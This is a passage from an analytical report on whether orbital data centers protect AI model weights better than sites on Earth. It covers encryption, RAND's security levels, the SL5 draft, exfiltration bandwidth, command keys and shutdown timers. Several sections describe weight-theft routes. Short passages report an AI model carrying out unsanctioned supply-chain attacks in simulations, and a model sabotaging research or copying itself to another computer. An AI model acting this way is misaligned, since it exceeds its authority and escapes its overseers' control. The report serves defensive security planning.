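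Once an attacker has recorded an upload, its encryption can't be fixed. Using a new key for each upload wouldn't help if the two sides agreed on the key using a broken algorithm, because the attacker could compute the key from the recording. Model weights lose some of their value as better models appear, and a thief who decrypts a recording in 2032 would get a five-year-old model. Medical records or government documents in the same recording might still be sensitive.

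Switching early uses little extra capacity. Signatures under ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, are at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. SpaceHSM's radio would need about eight seconds to send one, instead of a fifth of a second. The delay would be negligible on an orbital data center's fast links, so builders whose designs aren't final have little reason to rely on the old algorithms alone.

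### What AI-assisted attackers have done so far

The attacks investigators have seen are less sophisticated than those in laboratory tests. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent but exploited no new weaknesses. The attackers used software designed for authorized security tests, often with cheap open models.

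They looked for leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and weaknesses in the interfaces that programs use to exchange data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. A security company counted more than 8,000 computers running tools of this type, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

The NCSC's annual report covers the year to August 2026, mostly before this rise. It found that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began when attackers exploited a public-facing application or a remote-access service, misused a valid account, or tricked someone with a fraudulent message, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The Viasat attack started with a badly configured remote-access system, so a satellite's ground segment can have the kind of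 weakness these tools search for.

The gap between AI attacks seen in the field and those shown in the laboratory may be mostly a time lag. This autumn's open models were about as capable as closed ones from last spring, when Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulation of a weakly defended company. Most criminals also don't need new methods, because easy targets are still plentiful. Familiar attacks are also overrepresented in the record, because investigators are more likely to recognize them than attacks that use a previously unknown flaw.

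Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, but he cautions that AISI's test doesn't prove the models could evade a capable security team. The NCSC expects an AI-powered attack on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

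### Hands, rockets and missing links

An AI model can't plug in a USB drive, fit an interposer or attack through a link that doesn't exist. In an exchange like GoldenJackal's, the attacker's model would receive new results only when somebody carried the drive back. An attack that needed 200 rounds of commands and replies would take more than six months if the drive made one round trip a day.

The attacker could avoid the wait by running a model inside the isolated network. That would be difficult in most offices, but an AI data center already has the processors and the models. The Nx malware used its victims' coding assistants in a similar way. The attacker could also be the AI system inside the isolated network. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

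AI doesn't greatly reduce the resources needed to physically reach a satellite, since changing a spacecraft's orbit takes as much propellant as before. Better software might help a state that already has inspection satellites plan an approach, but other attackers would still need a rocket.

However, every working orbital data center has a network link. Google's prototype limits an attacker somewhat, because 15.4 hours of contact would take more than 90 ten-minute passes, but a model could do much of its work between passes, as the Hack-A-Sat teams did before their contest. Starmind's connection through Starlink is meant to serve customers continuously, so an attacker wouldn't have to wait for a pass.

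If AI tripled the command link's risk to 15 percent in the earlier calculation, which uses invented figures, the total risk would rise from 13 to 22 percent in orbit and from 21 to 29 percent on Earth. The machine in orbit would still be safer than the one on Earth, but slightly riskier than the one on Earth was before the increase.

Attackers would still need to go through people or suppliers to reach a machine with no usable link. A RUSI commentary argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable AI tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as rare skills, insiders, and operations that combine hacking with physical action. AI may also make some of that work easier. A model could earn developers' trust as Jia Tan did, by writing useful code and friendly messages, but under many names at once. Altering a chip or circuit board before launch would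 still require someone with access to it.

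## What experts recommend and what defenders lose without access

The best-funded intrusions rarely become public, so the record of past attacks doesn't fully show what the strongest attackers can do. Some specialists know of operations that remain secret, and their judgments can fill part of the gap. Much of the recent work on protecting AI models builds on one collection of specialists' judgments, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organization RAND (2024).

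### RAND's five kinds of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and 14 senior employees of leading AI companies. It used the interviews and published sources to list 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which attackers had already used against real systems. The experts estimated how likely each of five kinds of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company, on a scale from one to five. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND could only turn their answers into a rough consensus.

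RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each kind of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that makes copying weights harder, two independent layers of security |
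| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone on site, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about less capable attackers and ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about attacks by states and attacks that involve physical access, suppliers or spies, which matter most to the case for orbit. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

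Only seven of the 38 attack methods RAND lists are forms of unauthorized physical access. Orbit would block most of those seven, but a burglar could still break into the control center. The other 31 include bribing employees, stealing passwords and compromising suppliers, and RAND warns that strong protection against one type of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. These counts don't show how often attackers would use each method, but distance would be at best one of the eight layers that RAND's SL5 requires.

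### Progress toward Security Level 5

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft of a standard, assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

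Under the draft, an AI company keeps its most valuable models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves" that run only approved, signed software, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present whenever anyone works near the machines. Shielded racks weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

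Other researchers think a narrower version is already feasible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that only run finished models, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. The sites would have limited connectivity and fixed software, which would make them unsuitable for many commercial services. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) chose a similar design, with intermittent service, custom equipment, few people on site and no networking. An orbital data center would have nobody on site, but it would need a network link. Nvidia also wants its orbital computers to run the same general-purpose software as those on Earth.

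No existing data center meets SL5, according to Forethought, which cites a task force estimate that reaching it would take at least five years and substantial government support. AI companies don't publish enough to show which level each has reached. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, one of the task force's leaders said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which even SL2 rules out. The SL5 draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, so the models that most need this protection may be built before any data center can provide it.

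### A satellite measured against the draft

A satellite would fail several of the draft's requirements.

| Requirement for a weight enclave | Situation in orbit |
|---|---|
| No wireless equipment | Every link is radio or laser |
| Alarmed, hardened conduit around outside cables | Nothing encloses the beam |
| People carry large transfers out on encrypted disks | Nobody can collect a disk |
| Inspection of critical hardware before use and periodically afterwards | Inspection only before launch |
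| Guards answer an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes | Nobody can respond in person |

Thiergart and colleagues wrote these rules for buildings, so a satellite that breaks one isn't necessarily insecure. Distance can substitute for some of them. A radio signal is about 2.5 billion times weaker at 500 kilometers than at ten meters, which is nearly as large a reduction as the shielded racks provide. But a hostile payload on the same satellite would still be close enough to pick up the signal.

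The draft also leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance network connection against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row, so it requires people to physically carry any transfer too large for an enclave's outgoing limit. Forethought's proposal to launch satellites without model weights and transmit the weights later would break this rule, because the weights would have to leave an enclave on Earth over a network.

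### Links too narrow for a model

A hardware limit on outgoing data would stop malware from sending a model out through a fast downlink. The laser links that Axiom Space advertises, at 2.5 gigabytes a second, could carry a terabyte of weights in under seven minutes. For the theft to take a year, the owner would have to limit all outgoing traffic to about 250,000 bits a second. That is enough to send roughly five answers of a thousand words each every second, probably far fewer than a satellite with dozens of AI processors could produce.

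The draft suggests saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits incredibly useful, while others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

For a constellation, the limit would have to apply to the whole fleet's combined transmissions. If an attacker controlled 1,000 satellites carrying the same model, each could send a different thousandth of the file, and the attacker would have all of it in less than nine hours. The limit would also have to cover every outbound link, including a backup radio like Starmind's.

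A data diode is a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction. A satellite could use one for incoming questions and another for outgoing answers, with a separate computer checking the format of each. An attacker could still send an order in through one and get the result through the other, but would have to disguise both as normal traffic.

Low-bandwidth links protect large files much better than small secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques developers use to make models better or more efficient. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. An engineer can explain one of these techniques in a conversation, so a rival could still learn it from people on Earth while the model is in orbit.

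### Commands and keys

Authenticating every command would have protected ESTCube-1 and the open radio on OPS-SAT from strangers with a transmitter. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), an organization of space agencies, publishes a standard protocol for securing radio links with spacecraft. It lets operators choose authentication, encryption or both, so a satellite could follow the standard and still use encryption without authentication, which was Flying Laptop's weakness.

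An authentication check can't stop someone who has stolen the key. The SL5 draft therefore requires two people to approve sensitive operations. A satellite could enforce this by accepting new software only if it carried two signatures, made with keys kept in different buildings. The attackers who stole the signing keys for Stuxnet and Nx would then have had to steal a second key from the same organization.

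Making keys after launch, as Space Fabric does, keeps them from anyone who copied the machine's secrets on the ground. The owner should also be able to replace the keys later, in case someone steals them or radiation damages them. *Why is Space Cybersecurity Unique?*, a February 2026 security workshop paper by Thummala, Rice and Falco, explains that one flipped bit in a key could make a satellite reject its owner's commands. A flipped bit elsewhere could switch authentication off. The satellite therefore needs to check its stored keys and settings regularly and keep a protected way to restore them.

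The SL5 draft instead relies on a key set in the chip's fuses at the factory to give the chip an "unforgeable identity". This looks too optimistic, since researchers have already used software alone to read the secret behind AMD's attestations from a chip's fuses. A satellite could use its factory key once, to identify its chip during enrollment, and then rely on keys made in orbit. The owner would need an enrollment process that a thief with a copy of the factory key couldn't imitate, for instance one that also registers a second key from another manufacturer's chip.

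### Standards that don't yet meet

NIST has published voluntary security guidance for commercial satellites and the ground segment. The EU Space Act, as the European Commission proposed it in June 2025, would make cybersecurity rules mandatory from 2030 for operators that serve the European market, including foreign ones.

Work on AI data centers is at an earlier stage. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, consulted 21 experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* and found no security standard specific to such sites. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft published in July, starts from the architecture of scientific supercomputers. At a workshop that month, NIST (2026) hosted talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3. Owners of orbital data centers need rules for protecting both a spacecraft and valuable model weights,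 and they currently have to combine the two themselves.

Thummala and colleagues doubt that one detailed checklist could suit every spacecraft, because a small satellite with one ground station and a navigation satellite with a 15-year mission need different designs. They prefer setting security goals for each type of mission. A constellation of identical satellites is an easier case because its owner can check one design thoroughly and use it many times.

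### Parts from rival suppliers and seals that report

The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different companies at each end of a connection between sites, so that data passes through both. This follows the NSA's "Rule of Two" and guards against a compromised supplier like Crypto AG. If each device had an independent 3 percent chance of being sabotaged, the chance that both were sabotaged would be 0.09 percent. The benefit would be much smaller if the same agency had bought both suppliers.

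How the suppliers' devices are arranged matters as much as the number of suppliers. If half the satellites used one company's encryption device and half used another's, a thief would need only one bad supplier to read a link carrying the weights. The chance that at least one was bad would be about 5.9 percent, nearly double the risk with a single supplier.

Tamper-evident packaging helps reveal interference with hardware on its way to the rocket, similar to the Soviet bugging of typewriters and the CIA's overnight inspection of the Lunik. The draft recommends X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before critical hardware goes into use. It also recommends that chipmakers build tamper protection into AI processors, which might erase their secrets when they detect an intrusion.

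Nobody can inspect a tamper seal in person after launch, so a sensor has to report whether the seal has been broken. The sensor must withstand vibration, radiation and repeated heating and cooling without raising a false alarm. If an alarm automatically erased the cryptographic keys, a faulty sensor could do as much damage as an attacker, so the owner would need a safe way to load new keys.

### A way back in after a takeover

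The radio modules Planta's team tested had no fallback that would reliably survive an attacker's changes. Common safeguards, such as keeping two copies of the flight software and returning to the old copy if the new one fails, protect mainly against mistakes. An attacker with full control could overwrite both copies or make the faulty version appear to work normally.

A stronger recovery mode would use a small separate computer with its own receiver, its own keys and software that the main computer can't change. When it received a valid order, it would cut power to the main computer and reload that computer's software from a known good copy. A 2020 US presidential directive set a similar goal, saying that satellite operators should plan to keep or recover control of their spacecraft after an attack.

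The recovery computer would also give attackers another target, so it should accept very few commands. It should be able to erase the weights and keys but not send them to the ground. Its restart must leave authentication switched on. Thummala and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit fault-handling systems, for example by faking a sensor reading to force a satellite into an unnecessary shutdown.

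None of this would repair a hardware Trojan in the main processor, because any clean software the owner reloaded would still run on the compromised chip.

### What the owner can no longer do

Thummala and colleagues identify the permanent loss of hardware access as one of seven constraints that together make spacecraft security unusual. A satellite's owner can't replace a security chip or attach a probe to find out what went wrong. After the Viasat attack, investigators collected ruined modems from several countries and read their memory through debugging ports. Even then, they were unsure whether the evidence was intact. A satellite's owner has only the limited data the satellite sends down, possibly from the same computer the attacker altered. Even if a restart restores service, the owner may not know whether the intruder is gone.

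Slow links also make software repairs harder. According to the paper, a small satellite with a 9,600-bit-per-second link and ten minutes of contact a day can receive at most 720 kilobytes daily. At that rate, a 20-megabyte update would take four weeks. A satellite that reports an attack on one pass may have to wait until the next for an order, so the owner's response could take at least three hours plus the time for analysis. Starmind's laser network should avoid most of these delays.

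The workshop paper also partly supports the case for isolation. It notes that inaccessibility and extensive testing before launch limit the ways into a spacecraft, and that in practice the command link is the main one. Spacecraft engineers also build in protection against unknown faults, which can limit the damage from some attacks.

Hardware that breaks in orbit also stays broken. Forethought based its estimate of a 9 percent annual loss of computing capacity on a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100s on Earth, where Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days. Counting all 419 would give about 17 percent a year, so the estimate must leave out nearly half of them, presumably faults that didn't destroy a processor. Some of those faults might also be permanent in orbit. But a satellite's electronics aren't exposed to damage from dust or humidity.

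By the end of a five-year life, the satellites would have lost 38 percent of their capacity to failures. Because the loss builds up gradually, they would deliver about 20 percent less computing over the five years than they would without failures.

These failures could also hide sabotage. A fleet of 1,000 satellites with 72 AI processors each would lose about 18 processors a day. Nobody yet knows the normal failure rate in orbit, and the owner can't examine the dead chips. An attacker who disabled one extra processor a day might therefore go unnoticed for months.

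### Replacing satellites instead of repairing them

Forethought proposes treating satellites as disposable, since AI chips improve so quickly that owners would want new ones after about five years anyway. In its middle scenario, a gigawatt of computing costs $35 billion over five years in orbit, including an allowance for failed chips, and $37.6 billion at a data center connected to the grid. But the orbital figure assumes a launch price of $100 per kilogram, compared with about $1,500 in early 2026. At $250 per kilogram, the orbital cost would rise to $48.2 billion.

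Regular replacement also has security benefits. An owner who replaced a fifth of the fleet each year would renew all its chips and roots of trust within five years. A satellite with a 15-year mission would keep its original ones three times as long. Replacement also helps against missiles. By Forethought's cost figures, the computing hardware for a 250-kilowatt satellite would cost about $6 million, while an anti-satellite missile costs tens of millions. The comparison is less favorable to the owner if debris from one missile strike destroys several satellites.

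The owner needs to know what went wrong before ordering replacements. A new satellite with the same sabotaged part would have the same weakness, and the evidence would burn up with the old one on re-entry.

Forethought still concludes that orbit offers a "genuinely stronger posture" against the theft of weights. It argues that builders could leave out docking ports, external data connections and removable storage, so that even a spacecraft alongside would struggle to extract anything. This would make theft harder, although MEV-1 docked with a satellite that had no docking port. The conclusion seems reasonable for theft by people on site, but for theft over the network it depends on the measures above, most of which an owner could also use on Earth.

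### Inspections and the off switch

Governments may want to check that AI companies follow rules on dangerous models or unreported training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes usage reports and audits for the largest data centers. A RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries lists verification and enforcement among the four things that make such rules work. Inspectors could examine a satellite before launch, but afterwards they would have to rely on its signals.

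Defenders without access could still count the machines in orbit, because anyone can track satellites, whereas an ordinary-looking building on Earth could hide a data center. The size of a satellite's solar panels also limits how much computing it can do. But neither the count nor the panel size would reveal what the processors were computing.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the American AI safety research group MIRI, considers devices that intercept a data center's network traffic to check, for example, that the data center runs only approved models. For a data center in orbit, inspectors would have to install such a device before launch and trust it for the satellite's whole life. A device at the ground station would miss traffic between processors or between satellites, so a training run that sent nothing to the ground could go undetected.

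Shutting the machine off is also harder. On Earth, officials can enter a data center or cut its power. A satellite makes its own electricity, so operators would normally stop it by sending an order over the command link, which an attacker may control. Blocking its ground stations would cut off its users but leave the computer running, and the satellite might still reach others by laser.

A timer could help by stopping the satellite's computing unless a signed permit arrived every day. A separate circuit would enforce this so that software on the main computer couldn't override it. A jammer could then shut down the service by blocking the permit for a day. Longer permits would reduce that risk but give an intruder more time.

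The timer would also be useful if the AI model itself caused the problem. The SL5 draft describes a model that might sabotage research or copy itself to another computer as a distinct kind of insider threat. Launching a data center keeps staff away from the hardware, but it doesn't remove this threat, because the model runs on that hardware.

### Whose law applies in orbit

Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a space object "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in space. This contradicts Axiom Space's advertising, which says its orbital data centers operate "beyond national jurisdictions". Article VI makes countries responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorize and continually supervise those activities. SpaceX needed an American license for Starmind, as it does for Starlink, because it is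 an American company using radio frequencies that the FCC regulates.

No country owns orbit, and foreign police can't physically seize a computer there. But a court can still order the company operating it to hand over data, and governments can act against ground stations and staff within their borders. A customer who chose orbit to avoid American law would gain little if an American company operated the satellite.

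The country of registration may not be obvious to the customer. Axiom's first two nodes launched with satellites belonging to Kepler Communications, a Canadian company, so more than one government could have some authority over them. Forethought warns that AI developers might exploit such uncertainties. A company might also look for a country with lenient rules, as some shipowners do when registering ships, but the treaty would still require that country to supervise the company.
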